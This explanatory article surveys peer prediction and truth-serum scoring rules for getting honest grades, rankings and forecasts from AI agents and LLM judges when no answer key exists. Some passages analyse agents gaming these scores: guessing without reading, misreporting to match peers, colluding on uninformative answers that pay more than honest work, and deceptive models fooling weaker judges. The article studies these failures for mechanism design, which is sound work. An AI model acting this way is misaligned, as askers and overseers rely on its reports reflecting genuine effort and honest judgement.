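# Eliciting grades, rankings and forecasts from AI agents when the answers cannot be checked

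## Judging essays, products and startups without an answer key

Peer prediction is a family of methods for getting careful and honest judgements from several agents when nobody can check their answers. It scores each agent's report by how it relates to other agents' reports on the same item. Researchers first devised such methods for people. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named the approach in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), with product reviewers, journal referees and admissions committees in mind. The agent is now often a language model that reads an item and writes a judgement of it. The difficulty is much the same with people and language models. An agent has to do some work to form an opinion and then pass it on unaltered, and the person asking sees only the final report.

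### Four tasks and their missing answers

*Information Elicitation* (Wang, 2024), lecture slides from a market design course, lists four questions that have no answer key: what grade from A to E an essay deserves, which of two sets of product search results is better, whether a restaurant suits large groups, and which startup is more likely to succeed. In each case the agents' reports are the only input. The answer is missing for a different reason each time, and the reason affects what the asker can do about it.

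An essay's grade depends on the rubric, the list of criteria and weights the grader applies. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) re-examines a study in which three undergraduates scored 30 Korean essays, six by students and 24 by language models, on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44, and spelling and appropriate register accounted for 44.7% of that gap. But the students' essays had the highest or joint highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, so a teacher who cares mainly about those qualities would rank the two groups differently. The raters agreed fairly well on total scores, with an intraclass correlation of .821 (1 means exact agreement), but poorly on creativity of content (.405) and natural phrasing (.231). The sample is small, but when readers disagree this much about an essay's phrasing, it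 is unclear what its "true grade" would mean.

Two shoppers can type the same search query and want different results, one the cheapest option and the other the widest choice, and neither is mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that when criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle, there may be no "gold label", meaning a single correct rating to compare against. In the paper's experiments, the usual way of validating automated judges, which pools raters' votes into one label, could select systems that performed as much as 34% worse than those selected by other approaches.

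The restaurant question is more factual. Table sizes, noise and the kitchen's ability to serve twelve people at once all affect the answer, and an asker could settle it by sending several large parties on different evenings, though few would pay for that. Miller and colleagues describe a related case in which the facts exist but are not public. Only a product's owners know how often it breaks down, unless they tell others.

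The startups' outcomes will become known, but perhaps only after years, which is too late to motivate whoever is judging today. Miller and colleagues also point out that an outcome may depend on the reports themselves, as when a committee member can veto an applicant and so make her own low rating come true. Similarly, if investors act on the agents' verdict, the startup that the agents rated lower may fail for lack of money.

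*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 scoring methods and sorts unverifiable information into four classes by who can observe the truth and when. The four tasks fit into these classes roughly as follows.

| Who can observe the truth | Lehmann's examples | Where the four tasks fit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent, as far as the asker is concerned | Side effects felt in a drug trial; the effects of a policy; very long-term forecasts | The essay, the search results, usually the restaurant; startups over a very long horizon |
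| The agent has information now, and the asker will see the outcome later | Next quarter's demand for a product | Startups, if the result comes soon enough to reward |
| The agent observed it in the past, and nobody can observe it now | An eyewitness account of a crime | The restaurant, if the agent relies on an old visit |
| The asker will see it, but by then the reward is worthless | A firm's risk of bankruptcy; a global catastrophe | A startup that is itself paying for the forecast |

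The fit is inexact because a patient knows her own side effects, while each agent forms only an imperfect impression of an essay's quality. Lehmann notes that comparing reports can still work when impressions are noisy.

### Signals, reports and priors

Suppose an agent reads an essay and concludes that it deserves a B. That private conclusion is the agent's *signal*. The grade it gives the asker is its *report*, which may or may not be a B. The *prior* is the probability of each signal before anyone has read the essay. If 20% of past essays in the course got an A, 40% a B, 25% a C, 10% a D and 5% an E, those percentages are a reasonable prior for the next one.

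Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, find the same structure in conference reviewing, peer assessment among students and the comparison of chatbot answers. Evaluators have informative but imperfect signals that improve with effort, and there is often no objective truth to check their reports against. The prior makes this a problem because an agent can report a B without opening the essay, and the report will not look odd.

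### Paying for a forecast when the outcome arrives

When the truth eventually becomes known, *proper scoring rules* are a good solution that has existed for decades. A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that an agent gets the highest score on average by reporting its true belief. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other forecast scores lower on average.

Take tomorrow's rain, which an agent believes has a probability of 0.6. One plausible scheme pays the agent its stated probability *q* if it rains and 1 − *q* if it stays dry. As Wang shows, this scheme rewards exaggeration: an honest 0.6 earns 0.52 on average, while a report of complete certainty earns 0.60. Now let the scheme subtract a squared error instead, paying 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it rains and 1 − *q*² if it stays dry. The averages become

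- for a report of 0.6: 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76
- for a report of 1: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60
- for a report of 0.5: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.75

An agent with belief *p* that reports *q* loses (*q* − *p*)² on average compared with reporting *p*, so honesty is the unique best choice.

The squared-error score goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried about forecasters who gamed the scoring system. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". His score counts errors, so lower is better. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19, while stating the ten-day average chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

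Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write the reward as *S*(*P*, *x*), where *P* is the forecast and *x* is the event that happens. The value of *x* is known by tomorrow night for rain, but it stays unknown for years for the startups and never exists for the essay, so the asker cannot compute the reward. The same problem arises in training AI systems. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI weather reporter whose developers measure temperature, rainfall and wind but have no record of sunshine. The developers can reward correct answers about the wind, but they cannot check answers about sunshine.

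Lehmann advises using the truth whenever it is available, because under a proper scoring rule an agent that cares only about its average payment does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other agents do. This holds even when a check is unlikely, because multiplying a scoring rule by a small positive probability of verification doesn't change which report is best. The same reasoning supports spot checks and scoring forecasts whose outcomes may come late.

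### Flat fees and single judges

The simplest arrangement is to pay every agent the same fee, *w*, per essay. If a careful reading costs the agent *c*, reading earns *w* − *c* and guessing earns *w*, so an agent that cares only about its earnings will guess whenever *c* is above zero. Miller and colleagues add that raters who have formed an opinion may still shade it because they want to be nice, fear retaliation, or have a stake in the result. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a real example of a scheme that, like the flat fee, rewarded quantity and took no account of quality. Google's Local Guides programme, launched in 2015, gave people points for rating and describing places, and a storage upgrade after 200 contributions.

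For a language model, more effort means more computation. It can work through the restaurant's menu, floor plan and reviews, or it can answer from just the name and the type of food. A flat fee does nothing to discourage this shortcut, though whether a particular model takes it is an empirical question.

Many askers skip payment and put the question to one capable model, a *language model judge*. There is decent evidence that such judges can be useful. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 631 German student responses, scored on 103 criteria. Replacing one human rater with the best-performing combination of model and prompt kept or improved the raters' agreement on 91 of the criteria. This is less helpful to someone with no answer key, because the researchers needed the human ratings to find out which of their 523 configurations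 worked best. Agreement with human raters is also not the same as correctness, since people and models can share a bias.

The main weakness of a single judge is that nothing tests its answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) lists known faults. A judge may favour whichever option comes first, prefer text from its own family of models, or give a different verdict when the prompt changes. Adding judges and taking a vote helps less than one might expect. On five benchmarks that have reference answers, the majority verdicts of *panels* (groups of agents that judge the same items) were wrong in about 19% to 37% of cases. Each panel had 5 to 17 models. Models that learned from overlapping text can, in the paper's words, "agree for the same wrong reason". Better models would presumably lower those rates, but an asker without reference answers would still not know which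 verdicts were wrong.

Judgements become less reliable when the material comes from a system that is trying to mislead. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that language model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models five to twenty times their size. Most student essays will not pose this problem, but a startup pitch written with the help of a model stronger than the judge might.

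### Another agent's report as evidence

Peer prediction starts from the observation that when two agents examine the same item, what one finds is evidence about what the other will find.

In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A rater is pleased 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one, so the first rater has a 65% chance of being pleased. If that rater is pleased, the probability that the product is good rises from 50% to about 65%, and the chance that the next rater will be pleased rises to 71%. If the first rater is disappointed, those probabilities fall to about 21% and 54%.

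An honest report from the first rater moves the forecast of the second rater's report up or down, and this tends to make the forecast more accurate. If the first rater never tried the product, her report carries no such information, and the forecast should stay at 0.65 whatever she writes. The asker can therefore use the second rater's report in place of the missing *x* in the scoring rule and pay the first rater according to how well her report predicts it.

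The drawback of this substitution is that each agent's payment now depends on what the other agents do. The agents are therefore playing a game, which can settle into an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which no agent would gain by changing alone. Suppose five agents grade the essay. In a *truthful equilibrium*, each agent reports its signal, and honesty earns it the highest payment because the others are also honest. In an *uninformative equilibrium*, the agents report without regard to the essay, for instance by always writing "A". An agent that reads carefully then gains nothing, because the others' reports carry no information about the essay. Shnayder and colleagues note that peer prediction always has some uninformative equilibrium, so in practice designers try to make it pay less than honesty.

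Agents may also agree on something easier to judge than quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays and can see the length, the formatting and the number of grammatical errors at a glance. These cues take little effort to observe and differ from essay to essay, so reports based on them look informative and predict one another. Results with human subjects are correspondingly mixed, and Lehmann judges the evidence that these methods improve honesty to be limited and generally weak. Lehmann thinks this is partly because most of the rules are too complicated for people to understand, and an incentive that nobody understands has little effect. That obstacle may be smaller for a language model.

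Miller and colleagues mention that people can be rewarded with points, prestige or privileges on a website instead of money. Qiu and colleagues describe using a score for AI agents, either as the reward in training or as something the agent considers when it answers and tries to score well. Neither use guarantees honesty, and Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

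### Better reports and combined verdicts

*Eliciting* means getting each agent to look carefully and report what it finds, and *aggregating* means combining the reports into a single verdict. People often confuse these two aims, but they require different tools.

Suppose the five agents return B, B, B, A and C. A majority vote gives a B. Dawid and Skene published a more refined method in 1979, which Ba and colleagues describe as the first in a long line. It uses reports on many items to estimate both the likely true labels and each rater's characteristic errors. If one agent is habitually harsh, the method might detect this and give its C less weight. But it takes the reports as given, so if all five agents graded by length, it will find them consistent with one another and return, with high confidence, a B based on the essay's length.

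A peer prediction score, by contrast, can give an agent a reason to read carefully, but it does not determine the student's grade. An asker who needs one grade has to elicit careful judgements and then combine them. Eliciting has to come first because no way of combining the reports can recover a judgement that none of the agents made.

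## Scoring one grade against another agent's grade

When two agents grade the same essay, the asker can score each agent by comparing their grades. The obvious rule rewards agreement, but it can give an agent a higher score for hiding what it saw. The rules that correct this problem require the asker to know something in advance about how agents grade.

A small example with only two grades, A and B, can be used to compare the rules. One essay in ten is strong and the rest are weak. An agent sees an A (concludes that the essay deserves one) with probability 0.8 if the essay is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Otherwise it sees a B. The agents read separately, so their signals are related only through the essay's quality.

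An agent then sees an A with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. Both agents see an A with probability 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.145. The other combinations follow in the same way.

| | Peer sees A | Peer sees B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees A | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.35 |
| Agent sees B | 0.205 | 0.445 | 0.65 |

An agent that has seen an A should therefore think that its peer also saw an A with probability 0.145 / 0.35 = 0.414. After seeing a B, it should think the peer saw an A with probability 0.205 / 0.65 = 0.315. Seeing an A makes it more likely that the peer saw one too, but the peer still probably saw a B. This is because most essays are weak, and a single A raises the chance that this one is strong from 10% to only about 23%.

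### Output agreement

*Output agreement* gives an agent a score of 1 if its report matches the peer's and 0 otherwise. Suppose the peer is honest. If our agent's honest grade is A, reporting A scores 0.414 on average and reporting B scores 0.586. If its honest grade is B, reporting B scores 0.685. The agent therefore gets the higher expected score by reporting B in both cases, which it can do without reading the essay. Always reporting B matches an honest peer 65% of the time, compared with 59% for honest grading.

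Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreeing with the next buyer gives her a reason not to report the bad experience.

Honesty is an agent's best reply to an honest peer only if the agent always considers the grade it saw to be the peer's most likely grade too. If Pr(*k* | *j*) is the probability that the peer saw grade *k* when the agent saw grade *j*, the condition is Pr(*j* | *j*) > Pr(*k* | *j*) for every *j* and every other grade *k*. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call this condition *self-dominating*. They consider it reasonable when two people count the customers in the same restaurant at the same time, but too strong for product reviews, where an unhappy customer may think she got a bad sample.

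The condition depends on the mix of essays and on the agents' skill. If half the essays were strong, the same two agents would satisfy it. When one agent gave an A, there would be a 66% chance that the other also gave an A, and when one gave a B, there would be a 59% chance that the other did too.

The rule has nevertheless worked well in practice. In the ESP game, two players see the same image, type words separately and score when they type the same word. The game has collected labels for over 100 million images. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, studied what knowledge such a game elicits. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know the species.

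Their answer is that output agreement elicits *common knowledge*, meaning what all the players know, know that the others know, and so on. For any question the asker poses, there is an equilibrium in which the players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge, and any player who deviates alone does worse. This is a problem in the essay example, because an agent that has seen an A cannot rule out that its peer saw a B, and vice versa, so reading creates no common knowledge about this essay. The agents are left with the prior, under which the most likely grade is a B.

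Agents that anticipate each other can end up somewhere worse than the prior. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, the correct answer is "star" in one situation, with probability 0.40, and "triangle" in two others, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. Player 1 can tell only whether the star situation has occurred. Player 2 can tell only whether the 0.25 situation has occurred. The reasoning goes as follows:

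- Unless Player 2 sees the 0.25 situation, she thinks "star" slightly more likely (53%) and reports it.
- Player 1, even when he knows that the answer is "triangle", therefore expects "star" from her with a probability of 58%, and reports "star" as well.
- Player 2 now faces somebody who always reports "star", so she does the same.

Both players always report "star", although "triangle" is right 60% of the time. In the 0.25 situation, both know that "triangle" is right.

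Output agreement is still useful because the asker needs no knowledge of the agents and the reports can take almost any form. Waggoner and Chen mention audio transcripts, where agents are paid less the more edits it takes to turn one transcript into the other. The method suits questions that all careful readers would answer the same way, such as whether a restaurant's floor plan shows a table for twelve.

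### The 1/prior rule

Output agreement fails in the essay example because B is the safe guess. The *1/prior rule* removes that advantage by giving a higher score for a match on a rarer grade. The score is 1 divided by the prior probability of the matched grade, so a match on A scores 1 / 0.35 = 2.86 and a match on B scores 1 / 0.65 = 1.54.

Against an honest peer, an agent that has seen an A now expects 0.414 × 2.86 = 1.18 from reporting A and 0.586 × 1.54 = 0.90 from reporting B. After seeing a B, it expects 1.05 from reporting B and 0.90 from reporting A. Honest grading therefore earns 1.10 on average. An agent that writes a grade without reading earns exactly 1 on average, whichever grade it picks, because the payment for a match is inversely proportional to the grade's popularity.

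Suppose a rule awards *a* points for a match on A and *b* points for a match on B. An agent that believes its peer will report A with probability *p* expects a higher score from reporting A when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, that is, when *p* is above the break-even point *b* / (*a* + *b*). This point is 0.5 under output agreement and 0.35 under 1/prior. Our agent's *p* is 0.414 after an A and 0.315 after a B, so it reports honestly if the break-even point lies between those two numbers.

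With two grades, the prior probability of a peer's A is an average of its probability after the agent sees an A and its probability after the agent sees the other grade. So if seeing an A makes the peer's A more likely at all, the prior lies between those two probabilities. The gap between them can be very narrow, so the prior is the only break-even point that an asker who knows nothing else can be sure will work. This is the intuition behind a more general result by Faltings and colleagues, who prove that their version of the rule, the Peer Truth Serum, is unique up to a linear transformation under a particular restriction on how agents update their beliefs.

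In this example, both agents stay honest only if the asker's prior for A is between 31.5% and 41.4%. If the asker uses last year's figure, and 45% of essays got an A last year, every agent should write B. If the asker's estimate is 30%, every agent should write A. Faltings and colleagues suggest publishing a running tally of past reports so that the asker and the agents come to share a prior.

When there are more than two grades, an agent that saw *j* compares Pr(*j* | *j*) / Pr(*j*) for an honest report with Pr(*k* | *j*) / Pr(*k*) for reporting *k*. The honest ratio must be larger, so seeing a grade must raise the probability of that same grade by the largest factor. If the agents are interchangeable, Bayes' rule turns this into Pr(*j* | *j*) > Pr(*j* | *k*), which means a peer is more likely to have seen *j* when the agent saw *j* than when it saw any other grade. Beliefs that meet this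 condition are called *self-predicting*.

Divisive essays can give an agent a reason to misreport its grade. Suppose that 80% of essays are ordinary and get an A, B or C with probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5%. The other 20% are divisive, with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. A and C then have the same prior, 14%, so a match on either earns a reward of 7.14. An agent that has seen an A should suspect that the essay is divisive. The probability that its peer has seen an A is 19%, compared with 24% for a C, so the agent expects to earn more by reporting C than by reporting A.

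All these calculations assume that agents care about their average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show what happens if agents care about something else, such as a bonus for passing a threshold. Suppose the asker pays a bonus only for a score above 2 on a single essay, which an agent can get only through a match on A. An honest agent gets the bonus 14.5% of the time, while an agent that always writes A gets it 35% of the time.

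One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, which Miller and colleagues had already proposed for raters who dislike risk. A match on A would win a fixed prize for certain, a match on B would win it with probability 0.54, and a mismatch would win nothing. An agent that maximises its chance of the prize then also maximises its average score. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the lottery adds noise, so scores distinguish less well between careful and careless agents.

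### Turning a grade into a forecast

The method Miller and colleagues published in final form in 2005 also works for divisive essays. The agent still reports only a grade. The asker works out how an agent that sincerely gave that grade should forecast its peer's grade, then scores this forecast against the grade the peer reports.

In the two-grade example, a report of A becomes a forecast that the peer will report A with probability 0.414. A report of B becomes a forecast of 0.315. Under the squared-error rule from the rain example, the payments are:

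| | Peer reports A | Peer reports B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports A (forecast 0.414) | 0.657 | 0.828 |
| Agent reports B (forecast 0.315) | 0.531 | 0.901 |

Oddly, an agent that reports A earns more when its peer reports B, because even the forecast attached to an A puts the chance that the peer also reports A below 50%.

After seeing an A, the agent expects 0.757 from honesty and 0.748 from reporting B. After seeing a B, it expects 0.784 from honesty and 0.774 from reporting A. Honesty wins by about 0.01 each time, which is the squared distance between the two forecasts, (0.414 − 0.315)². (Miller and colleagues write the quadratic rule in a form that counts the error on both grades, which doubles the margin.)

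The squared distance also gives the condition for honesty. A false report lowers the agent's expected payment whenever it leads to a different forecast than the true report would, so honesty requires only that no two signals imply the same forecast. Miller and colleagues call this *stochastic relevance* and show that it fails only by coincidence. The divisive essays satisfy it. An agent that has seen an A gives its peer probabilities of 19%, 57% and 24% for A, B and C, and one that has seen a C gives 24%, 39% and 37%. Reporting C after seeing an A now lowers the agent's expected payment.

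The condition almost always holds, but the margin can be very small. In the two-grade example, an agent that skips the essay and writes B earns 0.7713 on average, while one that reads carefully and reports honestly earns 0.7747, so the reward for reading is 0.0034. Multiplying all the payments by a constant does not affect honesty, so the asker can raise this reward as far as necessary. If a careful reading costs the agent one cent, the multiplier has to be more than $2.92, which makes the average payment about $2.26.

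The asker can avoid most of that cost. As Wang notes, a scoring rule stays proper if the asker adds a different constant for each outcome, and the outcome here is the peer's report. The asker can therefore subtract 0.531 when the peer reports A and 0.828 when the peer reports B. Before multiplying, a mismatch then pays nothing, a match on A pays 0.126 and a match on B pays 0.072. The average payment falls to about 15 cents. For the same one-cent reading, the 1/prior rule pays about 11 cents on average.

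After this adjustment, the forecasting method is another way of giving a higher score for a match on the rarer grade. Its break-even point is 0.365, halfway between 0.315 and 0.414, so it leaves the same room for error on both sides. This is a modest improvement on 1/prior with two grades, and the advantage is larger with three or more.

| Rule | After seeing an A: pay for reporting A, for reporting B | Honesty needs | Asker must know |
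|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.414, 0.586 | Own signal is the peer's likeliest signal | Nothing |
| 1/prior | 1.18, 0.90 | Own signal gains most in relative probability | The prior of each grade |
| Forecast and quadratic score | 0.757, 0.748 | Every signal implies a different forecast | How often each pair of signals occurs |

The last column shows the main practical obstacle. If two honest agents have already graded a set of essays, the asker could count how often each pair of grades occurs. For product reviews, Miller and colleagues suggest grouping past products by their share of favourable ratings and seeing how common each group is. The agents don't have to calculate anything, but they must trust the asker to do the calculations correctly.

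The agents must also agree with the forecast attached to each grade. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, point out that two people who give a restaurant four stars may expect quite different ratings from others, because one is picky or especially fond of Chinese food. Suppose our agent sees an A but knows that its peer is harsh, and puts the chance of a matching A at 0.34. That is closer to the forecast attached to a B, so the agent expects a better score from reporting B. Miller and colleagues would let agents state such beliefs separately, preferably before they see the item. The 1/prior rule requires less agreement, since Faltings and colleagues allow each agent to update in its own way as long as its beliefs remain self-predicting. Lehmann thinks an asker is unlikely to know the prior and how the agents update in most real applications.

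### Ignoring the essay for more money

So far one agent has been choosing its report while the other stayed honest. If both stop reading, the payments look different.

| Both agents | Output agreement | 1/prior | Forecast and quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| Always report A | 1 | 2.86 | 0.66 |
| Always report B | 1 | 1.54 | 0.90 |

Under the 1/prior rule, two agents that always write A score 2.86 per essay, against 1.10 for honest work. Neither would gain by changing alone, because a B would never match. Always writing A is therefore an equilibrium, and it scores more than twice as much as the truthful one even though the grades carry no information about the essays. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, name two main limitations of the original peer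 prediction method. Its truthful equilibrium may not be the highest-scoring one, and it requires a known prior.

Under the unmodified quadratic score, two agents who always write A score lower on average than honest graders, but two who always write B score higher. Adding constants that depend on the peer's grade cannot fix this. The two agents could draw lots before each essay for a shared grade, with a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of B. Each grade would then come up as often as it does under honest grading, so the constants would add the same amount on average. But the agents would always match, and for a given report by the peer, a match scores higher than a mismatch. Drawing lots therefore scores higher than honest grading. Its average score is a weighted average of the scores for always writing A and always writing B, so at least one of those must also score higher than honest grading.

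Waggoner and Chen's 2013 paper proves that practically every payment rule has an equilibrium in which the agents' reports don't depend on the essay. The proof first considers the game without the essay, which is just a table of payments for each combination of reports. By a theorem of John Nash, any such game with finitely many agents and reports has an equilibrium, though the agents may have to randomise. This is still an equilibrium when the agents can read the essay, because an agent learns nothing useful from reading it if the others' reports don't depend on it.

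Agents may not find such an equilibrium even if it exists. People have found one in at least one experiment, but that doesn't show whether AI agents would. An asker with many essays can also use rules that compare grades across essays, which remove the reward for writing the same grade every time.

### Signals that no payment can elicit

Waggoner and Chen show that no rule can do without prior knowledge entirely. Without restrictions on what the agents know, no method can guarantee a strict equilibrium (one in which any agent who deviates alone expects a lower payment) that reveals more than common knowledge. They prove this by considering one expert among agents who have learned nothing about the item. The others' reports cannot vary with the truth, so for any given report the expert expects the same payment whatever she has observed. A report that is best for her in one case is therefore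 best in all of them, and she has no strict incentive to vary her report with what she observed.

Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, show that even an asker who knows how the agents' signals are related can strictly reward honesty only if the signals are stochastically relevant, meaning that different signals imply different beliefs about peers' reports. Suppose an agent divides its A essays into moving ones and merely correct ones, and its peers grade both sorts in the same way. The agent expects the same payment for any given report whichever sort it has read, so no rule can make it strictly better to report the difference. When signals are stochastically relevant, Zhang and Chen prove that a generalised form of Miller and colleagues' method makes honesty a strict equilibrium. They also give a version for an asker who does not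 know the prior, which has the agents supply the forecasts themselves and needs a slightly stronger condition.

The generalised form scores an agent against the reports of all the other agents together. This helps when the agent's signal carries little information about any one peer's grade but some about the combination of their grades, for example that two of them will probably disagree.

The choice of peers also matters. None of these rules rewards an agent for reporting an allusion that no one else on the panel would catch. But if the panel is made up of specialists who would all notice the allusion, and who know this about each other, it becomes common knowledge, and even output agreement can reward an agent for reporting it.

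## Asking agents to predict each other's answers

The 1/prior rule and the forecasting method require prior knowledge, which an asker with one new question and no record of past answers doesn't have. In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a method for this situation, the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each agent answers the question and forecasts what share of the other agents will give each answer, and these forecasts replace the missing prior.

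### An answer and a forecast

Suppose an asker shows 100 agents the same information about a restaurant and asks whether it suits large groups. Forty say "suitable" and sixty say "unsuitable". On average, the agents forecast that only 25% would say "suitable".

The first part of an agent's score, the *information score*, depends on its answer. It is the natural logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its average forecast share:

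- "suitable": ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47
- "unsuitable": ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22

"Suitable" is the minority answer, but it receives a bonus because it is more common than the agents predicted. Output agreement would favour "unsuitable", which matches a random peer's answer more often.

The second part, the *prediction score*, measures how accurate the agent's forecast is. If a share *x*ₖ of the agents give answer *k* and the agent forecast *y*ₖ, the score is the sum of *x*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ / *x*ₖ) over all the answers. A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other scores less. This is a proper scoring rule, with the agents' own answers as the outcome.

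Suppose the agents answering "suitable" forecast 40% and the others forecast 15%, which gives the average of 25%. Prelec's exact formula uses the geometric mean of the forecasts (it averages their logarithms), so the information scores differ slightly from those above.

| Agents | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 that say "suitable" and forecast 40% | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
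| 60 that say "unsuitable" and forecast 15% | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.39 |

Apart from rounding, the gains and losses sum to zero, so the agents are competing with one another. To keep any agent from owing money, the asker can add a constant to every score.

### Why an honest answer should beat the forecast

In this example, before looking at the restaurant, each agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a peer will find it suitable. An agent that finds it suitable raises that estimate to 40%, and one that finds it unsuitable lowers it to 15%, because each agent treats its own opinion as evidence about the others'.

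An agent that finds the restaurant suitable therefore expects about 40% of its peers to agree. It expects those peers to forecast 40% for "suitable" and the other 60% to forecast 15%, which gives an average forecast of 25%. It therefore expects "suitable" to be more common than predicted. An agent that finds the restaurant unsuitable expects 85% of its peers to agree and the average forecast for "unsuitable" to be about 81%, so it also expects its own answer to be more common than predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, compare this to an ordinary test, where two people may choose different answers and one of them will be wrong, but each does best to give the answer they believe.

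This reasoning uses best guesses, whereas an agent is really uncertain about the shares. The proof deals with that through Bayes' rule. Let *x* stand for the true shares, *j* for a peer's signal and *k* for the agent's answer. Then

*x*ₖ / Pr(*k* | *j*) = Pr(*x* | *j*, *k*) / Pr(*x* | *j*)

The left side is the answer's actual share divided by the peer's forecast of it, and the information score is the average logarithm of this ratio across peers. The right side is the factor by which the true shares become more probable when someone who knows *j* also learns *k*. So an agent that answers *k* gets a logarithmic score for the belief that *k* implies, minus a term that the agent cannot affect. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and the agent's own signal implies the belief it actually holds, so the agent maximizes its expected score by reporting that signal.

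The argument holds only if the other agents are honest and there are enough of them that the reported shares are close to the true ones and no single agent can move the reported shares. All agents must also start with the same prior, agents with the same signal must make the same forecast, and the agents' signals must be related only through the true shares.

Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, noting that like-minded people's forecasts vary considerably. Lehmann adds that public datasets often show very different priors. An asker could use the answers and forecasts to check whether priors differ, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so. In the example, the two groups' forecasts imply a prior of 0.15 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 20%. If forecasts from other pairs of agents implied very different priors, the asker would have reason to distrust the scores.

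The central idea is that those who give an answer expect it to be more common than others do. This has better support, at least for people. In 1977 Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Dozens of later studies replicated the result. An asker using language models can look for the same pattern by comparing the forecasts of agents that gave different answers. If agents predict the same share for each answer regardless of their own, the score gives them no reason to report what they found.

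Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If all 100 agents say "suitable" and forecast 100%, each scores 0, which is also the average total for honest agents. The asker can raise the honest agents' average by giving the prediction score less weight. In the example, honest agents average 0.11 on the information score alone, while agents that all say "suitable" still get 0.

### Small groups and private priors

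With few agents, the original formula can reward lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 paper, gives an example in which three agents judge a product. An agent that likes it puts the chance that a peer also does at 76%. An honest report then earns −0.45 on average and a false one earns 0.30. This happens because the formula estimates the share of agents who like the product from a single other report, smoothed to either one third or two thirds, both below 76%. With very many agents, an honest report earns 0.19 and a false one −0.24. The original formula also gives an unlimited penalty for a forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong.

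Witkowski and Parkes' solution needs only three agents. The asker moves the second agent's forecast up if the first agent answers "suitable", or down by the same amount if it answers "unsuitable". The amount is the distance from the forecast to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The asker then scores the result against the third agent's answer with the quadratic rule.

Suppose the second agent forecasts 15%, so the adjusted forecast is either 30% or 0%. If the first agent found the restaurant suitable, then after taking the second agent's signal into account, its own belief must be above 15%. That is closer to 30% than to 0%, and under the quadratic rule the closer forecast scores higher on average. A separate quadratic score rewards each agent's own forecast. The method still needs a common prior and works only for questions with two possible answers.

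*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) adapts the 1/prior rule to allow more than two answers. An agent whose answer matches its peer's earns 1 divided by the peer's forecast of that answer. An agent that found the restaurant suitable expects 0.40 / 0.40 = 1 from saying so. If it says "unsuitable", it expects 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71, because a peer that also says "unsuitable" will have forecast 85% for that answer. With three or more answers, beliefs must be self-predicting, as under the 1/prior rule, so the method can still fail on divisive items. Payments can also be very large. For example, a match on an answer that the peer forecast at 1% pays 100.

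Radanovic and Faltings also prove that the extra forecast is necessary when the asker doesn't know the prior, because no payment based on answers alone can make honesty an equilibrium for every set of self-predicting beliefs.

Radanovic and Faltings's next method, in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (2014), drops the self-predicting condition. An agent earns a score for its forecast and is penalized if it gives the same answer as its peer but a very different forecast. Suppose an agent found the restaurant unsuitable and forecasts 15%, but says "suitable". It risks a penalty because an honest peer that also says "suitable" would forecast 40%. Agents' priors may differ somewhat, as long as agents with the same signal make more similar forecasts than agents with different signals. The asker has to decide how large a difference in forecasts triggers the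 penalty, or bring in a third agent for comparison.

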